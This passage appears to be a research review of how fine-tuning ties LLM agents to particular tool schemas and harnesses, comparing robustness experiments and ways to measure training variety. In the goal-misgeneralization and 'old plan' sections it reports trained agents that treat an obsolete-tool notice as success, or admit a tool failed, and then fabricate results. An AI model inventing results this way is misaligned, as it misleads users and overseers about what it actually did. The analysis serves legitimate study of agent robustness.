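| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

The model solved 13.5% of tasks with the merged schema before any training and 2.7% after GRPO under the plain harness. The untrained model did better with the merged schema than with v1.0, so the merged schema was not harder in itself.

Kim and colleagues trained twelve agents, combining two model sizes, two training methods and three harnesses, and this is the only one that clearly fell below its untrained score. Increased reliance was much more common. GiGPO under the plain harness raised the 7B model's score by 73.6 points with v1.0 and by 19.7 with v2.0, so reliance grew by about 54 points even though both scores rose.

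Renaming alone had little effect on the 7B model but a larger one on the 3B model. After GRPO under the plain harness, the 3B model solved 56.0% of tasks with the original names, 19.7% with the new names and 5.2% with the merged schema, about the same as the untrained model's 5.4%. Even new prompt wording can lower success rates. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), Llama 7B trained with one prompt template in a household text game succeeded 90% of the time with that template and 72% to 79% of the time with three others.

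Interpreting the 10.8-point loss on v2.0 requires some caution. Kim and colleagues describe their three random seeds as part of the evaluation, so each score probably comes from a single training run, and another run might have given a different result. Part of the loss also has nothing to do with the schema. Nearly 3 of the 10.8 points come from tasks that ask the agent to examine an object under a lamp, and the trained agent failed all of those under every schema, including the one it trained with. About 7 points come from the simplest tasks, which ask the agent to put one object somewhere.

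### What the trained agents sent instead

To see why scores fell, Kim and colleagues sorted the GiGPO-trained 7B model's calls with the merged schema into three types. An *invalid* call has the wrong form, such as a tool name that doesn't exist. An *inadmissible* call has the right form but can't work in the current state, such as taking a mug from a closed cabinet. An *admissible* call has the right form and works.

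Invalid calls made up 81.2% of all calls with the plain harness and 75.1% with the middle one. With the rich harness, only 4.3% were invalid, but about a third of the remaining calls were inadmissible. The researchers did not publish this breakdown for the GRPO agent that scored 2.7%.

In their examples, the agents made the invalid calls `GoTo("countertop 1")`, `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")` and `navigate_to("countertop 1")`, none of which exists in any of the three schemas. The last one uses an allowed value of the `action` argument as a tool name, the same mistake that Qwen3-4B made with merged tools. Unlike AgentLM, these agents no longer used the exact old name, but they still treated each action as its own tool.

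A smaller test in WebShop changed the tools and had a similar result. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with a search tool and a general `Click` tool, then split `Click` into five tools, such as one that only selects product options. For the model trained using GiGPO with a plain harness, success fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after the split, and the average run grew from 5.0 to 10.6 turns. With a harness that also listed the options already selected, success fell only from 65.3% to 61.9%. They report no WebShop scores for the untrained model, so the test can't show whether training did harm or the five tools are harder for any agent.

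### Does a richer harness reduce reliance?

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents should train with an informative harness because it makes them more robust to new schemas. Their agents generally scored higher on v2.0 with more information, but the extra information also makes the task easier.

Building the list of usable tools requires knowledge of the simulator's state, and the list presumably gives the tools' current names, which would remind the agent of the new schema at every step. Even without training, the 7B model scored 22 points higher on v2.0 with the rich harness than with the plain one. After GiGPO training, the difference was 36 points, so more than half of it may have come from the extra information rather than from training.

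The gains from training show a less consistent pattern:

| Training | Gain on v2.0, plain | Gain on v2.0, middle | Gain on v2.0, rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −10.8 | +37.0 | +17.2 |
| GiGPO | +19.7 | +11.2 | +33.8 |

The rich harness beat the plain one with both GRPO and GiGPO, but the middle harness did best with GRPO and worst with GiGPO. If each result comes from one training run, chance could explain some of these reversals.

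Another of their experiments gives clearer evidence that training changes how a model uses its prompt. They took agents trained under the plain harness and tested them with the rich one, still with v1.0. The untrained 7B model had gained 22 points from that switch. The GRPO agent gained nothing, scoring 55.6% with the plain harness and 55.4% with the rich one. It still solved none of the lamp tasks, although the rich harness includes the rule that turning on the lamp while holding the object completes them. The agent seems to have learned to act without using that part of the prompt.

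Another 100 training steps with the rich harness partly reversed this in the 3B model. After GiGPO training with the plain harness, the model scored 67.6% when it first received the rich one and 75.9% after the extra steps. A model trained with the rich harness from the start scored 82.1%.

### The same requests in one schema or seven

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* compares two versions of Qwen3-4B trained on the same 2,000 requests, one with every request in the original schema and the other with the requests rotated over seven schemas. This varies the training schemas without adding tasks. The seven schemas included the original, one merged tool per domain, transactions, reference resolution and schema discovery.

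They trained models on each set in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated correct sequences of calls. In reinforcement learning, which again used GRPO, it tried the tasks itself and earned a reward for the right actions. The table shows the untrained model's success rate in percent, followed by the change in percentage points after each kind of training, averaged over three runs.

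| Schema at test | Untrained | Imitation, original only | Imitation, mixed | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| One merged tool | 36 | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28 | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Reference resolution | 77 | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| Schema discovery | 7 | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |
| All functions in 12 merged tools | 66 | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |

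Imitation training on the original schema lowered performance under several others. The largest loss, 26 points, came when the functions of all 12 domains were presented as 12 merged tools. Reinforcement learning on the original schema did not lower performance under any of the twelve schemas in the main comparison, but it left most of the gaps between schemas. The gap between the original schema and the transactions schema was 49 points before training and 52 after. Training on mixed schemas reduced it to 19. Because the requests were the same, this is good evidence that training on a schema reduces the loss from switching to it.

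The phrasing of the training requests may have added to the harm from imitation, because they followed templates while the test requests used everyday language. In a separate comparison with 1,000 examples, rewriting the training requests in everyday language raised average success across ten schemas from 57% to 71%. Phrasing can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning used the same templated requests without harm. Imitation results also varied widely between runs, with success on the original schema ranging from 42% to 84% across four runs on the seven-schema mixture.

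### Familiar changes and new ones

To test whether variety in training helps with unfamiliar schemas, the researchers trained another model by imitation on seven kinds of change and tested it on others. These are its gains over the untrained model:

| Schema at test | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Changes seen in training | +14.6 |
| A stronger version of one of them | +11.2 |
| New combinations of them | +8.8 |
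| New ways of splitting and grouping tools | −2.4 |
| New class-level structures, such as schema discovery | +1.2 |

The model could handle new combinations of changes it had seen but gained almost nothing on new kinds of change. Reinforcement learning had a similar limit on four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools. The model trained on mixed schemas gained an average of 3 points on the schemas it had trained on and 0.3 points on the rest.

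The paper concludes that training repairs performance on a schema only when that schema appears in the training data. Some of its smaller experiments don't fit this rule. Imitation of transactions alone raised success with one merged tool from 37% to 75%, and with schema discovery from 7% to 35%. A model may learn to read the tool definitions when it practices with a single unfamiliar schema, but not when it practices with one it already handles well.

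Rejected calls may be part of the reason. When the model trained on transactions by reinforcement learning, its success with schema discovery rose to 49% if the environment rejected malformed calls, but stayed at about 8% if the environment carried them out anyway. Each figure comes from one run, but the difference is large. Tajdini and colleagues built a training method on a similar idea, pairing each training interface with an altered copy in which only the descriptions and argument definitions identify the right tool. They report that agents trained this way handle changes held out from training better than agents given ordinary training on several interfaces.

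### Trained agents that carry on with the old plan

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, compared imitation and reinforcement learning in a small world of 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers and prices. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples until it did almost perfectly with the original tools, then changed the tools and their responses.

One test kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid using it. In another, calling a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, along with the name of a replacement. The agent trained by imitation often treated this notice as a success, made up the result it had expected and continued with its plan. The agent trained by reinforcement learning switched to the replacement.

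The table shows how many points of accuracy the imitation agent lost after 800 training steps. In the third test, the researchers reversed the order in which two tools depend on each other. The last column shows the agent's results after 800 steps on data in which 30% of the examples had deliberate disturbances, such as renamed tools, rewritten descriptions and unexpected replies.

| Change | Untrained | Imitation | Imitation with disturbances |
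|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tool now forbidden | −29.8 | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| Tool names its replacement | −8.5 | −45.3 | −5.3 |
| Order of tools reversed | −8.5 | −28.0 | −9.8 |

The untrained model had less accuracy to lose, so comparing the first two columns overstates the effect of training. The last two columns are a better comparison because both agents had the same amount of training. Varying the examples removed most of the accuracy loss.

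The disturbances included messages that redirect the agent to another tool, so the second test was not new to it. The reversed-order test is more informative because none of the disturbances the researchers describe reverses the tools' order. Training with only renamed tools and rewritten descriptions reduced the reversed-order loss from 28.0 points to 10.6. This is more transfer to a new kind of change than in the schema experiments on Qwen3-4B, perhaps because both changes required the agent to read descriptions.

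Lv and colleagues say that robustness declines as training goes on, but in their imitation results the losses are largest at the first checkpoint. The loss on the forbidden tool was 67.7 points after 200 steps and 50.4 after 800. In this case, most of the reliance appeared early and longer training did not increase it.

### Why did one study find harm and the other none?

Reinforcement learning on one schema left Qwen2.5-7B worse with merged tools than before training, but made Qwen3-4B better with them. The two experiments differed in many ways:

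| | Qwen2.5-7B, plain harness | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Up to 50 turns of searching and moving objects | One to six actions, all stated in the request |
| Success before training | 7% | 77% |
| Practice attempts | Up to 64,000 | At most about 19,000 |
| Penalty for moving far from the original model | Small | None |
| Change at test | New names, 13 tools merged into 5 | All tools in a domain merged into one, old names kept as options |
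| Gain with the training schema | +48 points | +5 points |
| Gain with merged tools | −11 points | +11 points |

The most plausible explanation is that the models differed in how much they had to learn through the one schema. Qwen3-4B could already do most of the tasks, so training changed its performance little. Qwen2.5-7B learned nearly all of its skill at the household tasks by practicing with the 13 original tools, and it had far more practice during which that skill could become tied to them.

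The severity of the change also matters. Renaming alone did not hurt the 7B model's performance, which collapsed only when merging was added. For Qwen3-4B, merging left the old function names in place, which may have made the new form easier to work out. The penalty for moving away from the original model can't explain the difference between the two models, because it should have protected the 7B model.

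The conflict is also smaller than the two headline results suggest. Eleven of the twelve agents that Kim and colleagues trained did about as well with merged tools as their untrained versions, or better. And Qwen3-4B did get worse in one case, when training on transactions alone without the penalty lowered its success with reference resolution from 77% to 63%. Reinforcement learning on one schema can therefore do harm in either setting, but usually doesn't.

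Researchers could find out which difference matters most by saving copies of the 7B model throughout its household training and testing each with the merged schema. If harm appeared only after large gains with the original schema, the amount learned through that schema would be the likely cause. They would need several training runs to rule out chance.

### Lost competence or a wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with an agent trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*,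 also distinguish an agent that fails because it has lost its skills from one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

The drops under new schemas look like lost skill. An agent that sends `GoToDiningTable` to an environment without such a tool gets an error and doesn't move. Most invalid calls of this kind show that the agent can't operate the new interface, but not what it would do if it could, so they aren't evidence for or against its having the right goal. Inadmissible calls are also failures of competence, because the agent has misjudged what is possible in the current state.

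An agent that had learned the wrong goal would fail differently from one that could not operate a new interface. Suppose that in training, an agent always received the message "Order placed" when it completed a purchase. In a new version of the shop, a preview tool returns the same message without buying anything, and its description says so. If the agent searches well, picks the right lamp, uses the preview tool and stops, it has shown that it can operate the new interface. If it does this repeatedly, even after showing in other tasks that it understands the difference between previewing and buying, it might be pursuing the message rather than the purchase.

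The closest case in these experiments comes from Lv and colleagues. When a necessary tool failed and had no replacement, the agent trained by reinforcement learning often said the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer. It had understood the error, so it hadn't misread the interface. In training, every question had an answer and the reward never favoured admitting defeat, so the agent may have learned to answer even when it couldn't find a true answer. However, the untrained model also refused in only 12% of such cases, so training can't have created most of this behaviour. The failed tool also made the task impossible, whereas a perturbation test of the interface leaves the task solvable.

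## Can the spread reveal how varied the training interfaces were?

The spread gives only a rough hint of how varied the training interfaces were. When researchers control the training, varied interfaces usually make a model less sensitive to new ones. But models with equally varied training can have very different spreads, and the same model can look almost independent of its interface in one test and clearly reliant on it in another. To estimate the variety of a hidden training set, researchers would first have to measure the spreads of similar models whose training they know.

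### Measuring variety in a known training set

Anyone who can see the training set can measure its structural variety directly. Suppose that a developer trains an agent in ten environments. Each environment's interface has three components with two versions each: original tool names or aliases, accessibility trees or screenshots, and a complete or summarised history. That makes eight possible interfaces. Sets A and B each use four of them:

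| Tool names | Observation | History | Environments in set A | Environments in set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tree | Complete | 6 | 3 |
| Aliases | Tree | Complete | 2 | – |
| Original | Screenshot | Complete | 1 | – |
| Aliases | Screenshot | Summarised | 1 | – |
| Original | Screenshot | Summarised | – | 3 |
| Aliases | Tree | Summarised | – | 2 |
| Aliases | Screenshot | Complete | – | 2 |

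A simple count gives four interfaces for both sets, although one interface dominates set A. Entropy takes this into account. If $p_k$ is the share of environments that use interface $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = 2^H.$$

The effective number $N_{\text{eff}}$ is how many equally common interfaces would have the same entropy.

Unlike those two measures, the Hamming distance reflects how different the interfaces are. It is the number of components in which two interfaces differ, so the first and fourth rows have a distance of 3. A researcher can average it over all 45 pairs of environments.

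Pair coverage measures how many combinations of two components' versions occur. Each of the three pairs of components has four possible combinations, which makes 12 in total. Set A never combines a summarised history with original names or with trees, so an agent trained on it could learn to use summaries only when it also sees aliases and screenshots.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct interfaces | 4 | 4 |
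| Entropy (bits) | 1.57 | 1.97 |
| Effective number | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Average Hamming distance | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Pairs of versions covered | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

These numbers depend on how the researcher divides the interface into components. Hamming distance also gives every change the same weight, so renaming tools counts as much as switching from trees to screenshots.

The idea that variety removes dependence comes from robotics, where Tobin and colleagues (2017) called it domain randomization. They trained a vision model on simulated scenes with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it could then locate real objects. Likewise, if a tool's name keeps changing during training, an agent can't succeed by always outputting `click`.

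### Choosing 18 harnesses out of 243

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea by varying five components of a harness. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote two variants of each:

| Component | Base version | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Direct instructions | The same rules inside a product description | The same rules inside a story |
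| Tools | Original names | Related aliases, plus fake tools | Opaque identifiers, plus fake tools |
| Observations | Raw tool output | Output with invented server details | Output with tags for exit code, duration and so on |
| History | Complete | Summarised except for the last five turns | Summarised except for the last three, with the summary in a file |
| Workflow | Free | Plan first | Plan first and check progress every three steps |

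Five components with three versions each make $3^5 = 243$ possible harnesses. Bai and colleagues chose 18 for training so that each version appears in six of them, and any two versions of different components appear together in exactly two. No smaller set could be balanced this way, because the versions of two components can pair in nine ways. Each pair must appear equally often, so the number of harnesses must be a multiple of nine, and a known lower bound for such designs requires at least 11.

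They trained two Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning on tasks that involve files and tools in a workspace. Each task came with a harness drawn at random from the 18. In the next training step, the model attempted the same task with the other harness most similar to the first. A comparison model received the same amount of training with only the base harness.

They tested on 18 other combinations from the 243 and on Claude Code and OpenClaw, two complete harnesses not used in this training. The table shows scores after training with GRPO, averaged over three benchmarks. The averages for the held-out combinations and the untrained models are calculated from the separate benchmark scores.

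| Model | Test harness | Untrained | Trained on one harness | Trained on 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Held-out combinations | 19.3 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| | Claude Code | 24.5 | 28.6 | 37.2 |
| | OpenClaw | – | 32.0 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Held-out combinations | 30.8 | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| | Claude Code | 32.0 | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| | OpenClaw | – | 36.7 | 41.2 |

Varied training helped both models in every unfamiliar harness. It also helped when training used PPO, a second reinforcement-learning method. Some of the improvement may be in general skill, because when GPT-5.4 rated the agents' runs, the largest gains were in keeping track of progress, following the required workflow and recovering from errors. Handling of unfamiliar tools improved less.

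### One model, two verdicts

Bai and colleagues also tested the larger model in the base harness on one of the benchmarks, ClawGym-Bench, which makes it possible to calculate the gaps:

| Training | Base harness | Held-out combinations | Claude Code | Gap, held-out | Gap, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

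The model with varied training would look nearly independent of its harness in a test of only the held-out combinations, but clearly reliant on it in a test of only Claude Code, where the model loses 10 points. Varied training closed 91% of the gap on the held-out combinations and 27% of the gap on Claude Code.

The held-out combinations are an easier test because the model had trained with every version of every component, just not in those arrangements. Training transferred better to new combinations than to new kinds of change, as it did with the tool schemas in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*.

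None of the four gaps measures structural reliance alone. The fake tools give the agent more to sort through, the summaries may drop details it needs, and the workflow variants add steps. But the model with varied training loses only a point, so these variants can't be much harder for a model that has practised with them. Most of the other model's 11.7-point gap therefore comes from lack of practice. That model may have formed a habit tied to the base harness, or it may never have learned to ignore fake tools.

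Claude Code's gap is harder to interpret because Claude Code may simply be a difficult harness for Qwen models. The study doesn't report the untrained model's score in the base harness, which would help show whether it is.

### More harnesses were not always better

Bai and colleagues then gave Qwen3-4B the same amount of training with different sets of harnesses. The scores for three harnesses are calculated from the published gains.

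| Training harnesses | ClawGym-Bench, held-out | ClawGym-Bench, Claude Code | PinchBench, held-out | PinchBench, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| 3, containing every version once | 48.8 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| 18, chosen at random | 47.9 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| 18, balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 51.5 |

Three well-chosen harnesses did about as well as 18 random ones. This may be partly explained by how many pairs of component versions a set covers. The five components have 90 possible pairs of versions, and a random set of 18 harnesses would typically miss about ten of them, while the balanced set includes them all.

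Training on all 243 harnesses produced lower scores than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the harnesses used for testing. Measured by count or effective number, the full set would be far more varied than the 18. Both sets cover every pair evenly, and their average Hamming distances are similar, at 3.3 for the full set and 3.5 for the 18.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the variety was organised under a limited budget. With 300 steps of 16 tasks each, the model would train on each harness about 267 times if there were 18 harnesses, but only about 20 times if there were 243. However, each version of a component appears in a third of the training tasks in both cases, so the model gets the same amount of practice with each version.

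The comparison also changed how much the harnesses differ from each other. The harness most similar to any given one always differs from it in one component in the full set and in two in the balanced 18, so each task came with more variation when the model trained on fewer harnesses.

How the researchers assigned harnesses to tasks mattered, even when they used the same 18 harnesses. On the held-out combinations in ClawGym-Bench, Qwen3-4B scored 48.2 with one harness per task, 52.8 with two similar ones, 50.5 with two random ones and 49.6 with four similar ones. Bai and colleagues averaged three evaluation runs but don't mention repeating the training, so chance variation between training runs may account for some of these differences.

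### Using other harnesses only after failure

In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use variety more selectively. They edit a base harness to create 19 "sibling" harnesses, each addressing particular failures. One sibling, for example, reminds the agent to read every page of a list before answering.

During training, the model first attempts each task eight times in the base harness. If every attempt fails, a group of language models picks eight sibling harnesses, and the model tries the task once in each. These attempts replace the failed ones because GRPO compares rewards between attempts, so the model would learn nothing from eight failures.

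The researchers compared this method with fixed mixtures of harnesses. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B solved at least once in three attempts. All attempts used the base harness.

| Training | AppWorld | SWE-Gym | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base harness only | 60.3 | 24.4 | 66.7 |
| Half base harness, half Claude Code | 57.6 | 25.6 | 65.7 |
| Base harness and four siblings | 58.8 | 26.9 | 64.7 |
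| Harness-S | 67.6 | 38.8 | 73.3 |

The fixed mixtures changed scores by less than 3 points in either direction, which could be due to chance. Harness-S helped much more, but its siblings contain useful advice, so the gains don't come from variety in surface form alone.

A score in one harness can also be misleading about where a model was trained. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested the models in Claude Code, Harness-S, which had not trained there, did better than the model that had done half its training there. But Harness-S scored lower in Claude Code and OpenClaw than in its own base harness.

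Training also narrowed the gap between harnesses. Before training, the model scored 14.2 points higher on AppWorld when it used whichever harness the language models ranked first for each task, sibling or base, than when it used only the base harness. After Harness-S training, the gain was only 0.8 points. The model may have learned the siblings' advice, but its score in the base harness had also risen from 42.6 to 67.6, and a better agent may need less advice wherever it learned its skills.

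### What laboratories disclose

A few developers describe how they vary harnesses in training. The fullest account is the KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The team randomly rewrites tool names, argument conventions, output formats and prompt templates while keeping what the tools do the same. It also trains the model by reinforcement learning in several complete harnesses, including mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and OpenHands. The harnesses differ in how the model writes tool calls, how much history it sees and how much planning they impose.

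The team calls this a form of domain randomization and argues that useful differences between harnesses matter more than the number of harnesses. But it evaluated the model in Claude Code, one of the training harnesses, so its main results don't show how well the model performs in an unfamiliar one.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) lists six harnesses that supplied recorded runs for training: SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. More training on one harness's runs improved performance in that harness but transferred only weakly to others. Training on SWE-agent runs helped moderately in OpenHands, but training on OpenHands runs helped little in SWE-agent. The Qwen team attributes the difference to OpenHands being highly specialised for software engineering.

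In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained one model in the OpenClaw and Claude Code harnesses together. It matched or slightly beat models trained in only one of them, even though each training step was no larger. This shows that a model can learn two harnesses at once without an evident loss in either, but they didn't test this model in a third.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, gives less detail. Its *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes how a model can work well in one harness and badly in another. MiniMax had first expected that adding more tools would make its M2 model general, but later decided that the real goal was robustness to perturbations. It describes the performance of a later model, M2.1, as stable across harnesses. Its *Forge* (2026) presents the training system behind M2.5. The system can work with any harness, but this doesn't show which harnesses MiniMax used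 or how often.

These disclosures don't include enough information to calculate the measures in the toy example. A list of harness names gives a minimum count, but entropy requires each harness's share of the training, and pair coverage requires each harness's components. KwaiKAT's list ends with "etc.", so its count is also incomplete.

### Why the inference fails in reverse

Bai and colleagues' experiments directly test whether equal variety produces equal results. They trained four copies of Qwen3-4B, each in a different single harness, so all four training sets had an effective number of 1. The models' average scores in Claude Code were 28.6, 32.7, 33.1 and 36.1. The best model came within about a point of the one trained on 18 harnesses. The best model's harness had aliases and fake tools, summarised histories, and regular planning and checks, which may have prepared it well for a complex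 harness like Claude Code.

An agent with narrow training can also show a small spread if the test changes are mild. *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?*, a student report by Liu and Sjoqvist, found that an agent trained in a single environment coped with superficial prompt changes but not with new environments. This is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that renaming tools hardly affected a 7B model trained on one schema, while merging tools sometimes did.

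Models of different ability can have different gaps between interfaces even when their training isn't known to have differed in variety. Before Song and colleagues trained their models, Qwen3-8B scored 16.5 points lower on ClawGym-Bench in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. The gap was 8.1 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 8.9 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. On PinchBench, the 8B model's gap was 27 points, while the largest model did slightly better in Claude Code. The models all belong to the same series, so differences in ability are at least as plausible an explanation as differences in interface variety.

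Scores near 0 or 100% hide sensitivity. Suppose a new interface always halves an agent's odds of success:

| Score with the old interface | Score with the new interface | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 4.5 |
| 4% | 2.0% | 2.0 |

The interface has the same effect on the odds in each row, but an outsider who looked only at the drops might conclude that the second and third agents had much more varied training.

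A model can learn interface formats in pretraining that a list of its training harnesses wouldn't show. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen team converted public code changes into training examples in both string-replacement and patch formats. The model could therefore know both editing formats before its first agent run. If it scored equally well with both, an outsider might wrongly credit varied agent training.

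The training method also matters, but its effect isn't consistent. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning on a 30B Qwen3 model. In MLE-Agent, an unfamiliar harness, the model produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time after imitation and 83.9% of the time after reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction when they trained models only in OpenClaw and tested them in Claude Code. Their 30B model averaged 38.1 after imitation and 36.3 after reinforcement learning.

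A small spread might be only weak evidence of varied training, even if varied training nearly always produces one. Suppose that 90% of models with varied training have small spreads, but so do 60% of models with narrow training, because many of them are capable enough to follow any clear tool description. If both kinds of training are equally common, a small spread raises the probability of varied training only from 50% to 60%, while a large spread lowers it to 20%. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for commercial models.

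### Calibrating the inference

Researchers could estimate the missing relationship by training copies of one model on known amounts of variety. They might use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 interfaces, with the same tasks and the same total number of attempts, and repeat each training run several times. They would then test every copy on the same unfamiliar interfaces and fit a curve to the average gaps, for example

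$$g(n) = a + \frac{b}{n^c},$$

where $n$ is the number of training interfaces, $a$ is the gap that no amount of variety removes, and $b$ and $c$ describe how much the gap falls and how quickly. To estimate the variety behind a model with hidden training, they would measure its gap $g$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \left(\frac{b}{g-a}\right)^{1/c}.$$

Suppose the fit gives $a = 5$, $b = 7$ and $c = 1$:

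| Training interfaces | Expected gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 5.4 |

A hidden model with a gap of 7 points would have an estimated $7/(7-5) = 3.5$ interfaces. But if individual models vary around the curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, gaps from 5 to 9 are plausible for such a model. The lower limit for $n$ is then $7/(9-5) = 1.75$, and there is no upper limit, because the curve never quite reaches 5. A gap of 12 is more informative, because the plausible gaps then run from 10 to 14 and all imply a single interface. In this example, the test can detect very narrow training but can't distinguish eight interfaces from eighty.

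The Qwen team's report comes closest to publishing such a curve, showing that training on more tool-call templates made the model more robust to new formats. But Bai and colleagues' results show that a curve based only on the number of interfaces would not be enough. Qwen3-4B scored about 48 on the held-out combinations in ClawGym-Bench both after training on 18 random harnesses and after training on the 18 balanced ones with one harness per task. It scored almost the same after training on three balanced harnesses. Scores fell again with all 243 harnesses, so one score could correspond to two very different amounts of variety. A calibration would have to separately vary the number of interfaces, their balance and their assignment to tasks.

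It would also apply only to models that resemble the copies in size, pretraining, training method and amount of practice. Outsiders can make matching copies for a model fine-tuned from open weights, but not for a commercial model whose base version they can't train. Before trusting the method, researchers could test it blind by having one team train extra copies and another estimate how varied the training interfaces were without being told. They could then try the method on open models whose developers list their training harnesses.

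Separate gaps for each kind of change would reveal more than a single spread. Bai and colleagues' 30B model had a gap of 1 point on recombined parts and 10 points in Claude Code, as one would expect if its training covered those parts but not Claude Code. However, an outsider would see this pattern only if they happened to test the same parts. Errors can offer more specific clues. An agent that calls a tool its current schema doesn't declare may be repeating a name from its training, as AgentLM did with `click`. Such an error can help identify one interface the model has seen, but it doesn't show how many others there were.
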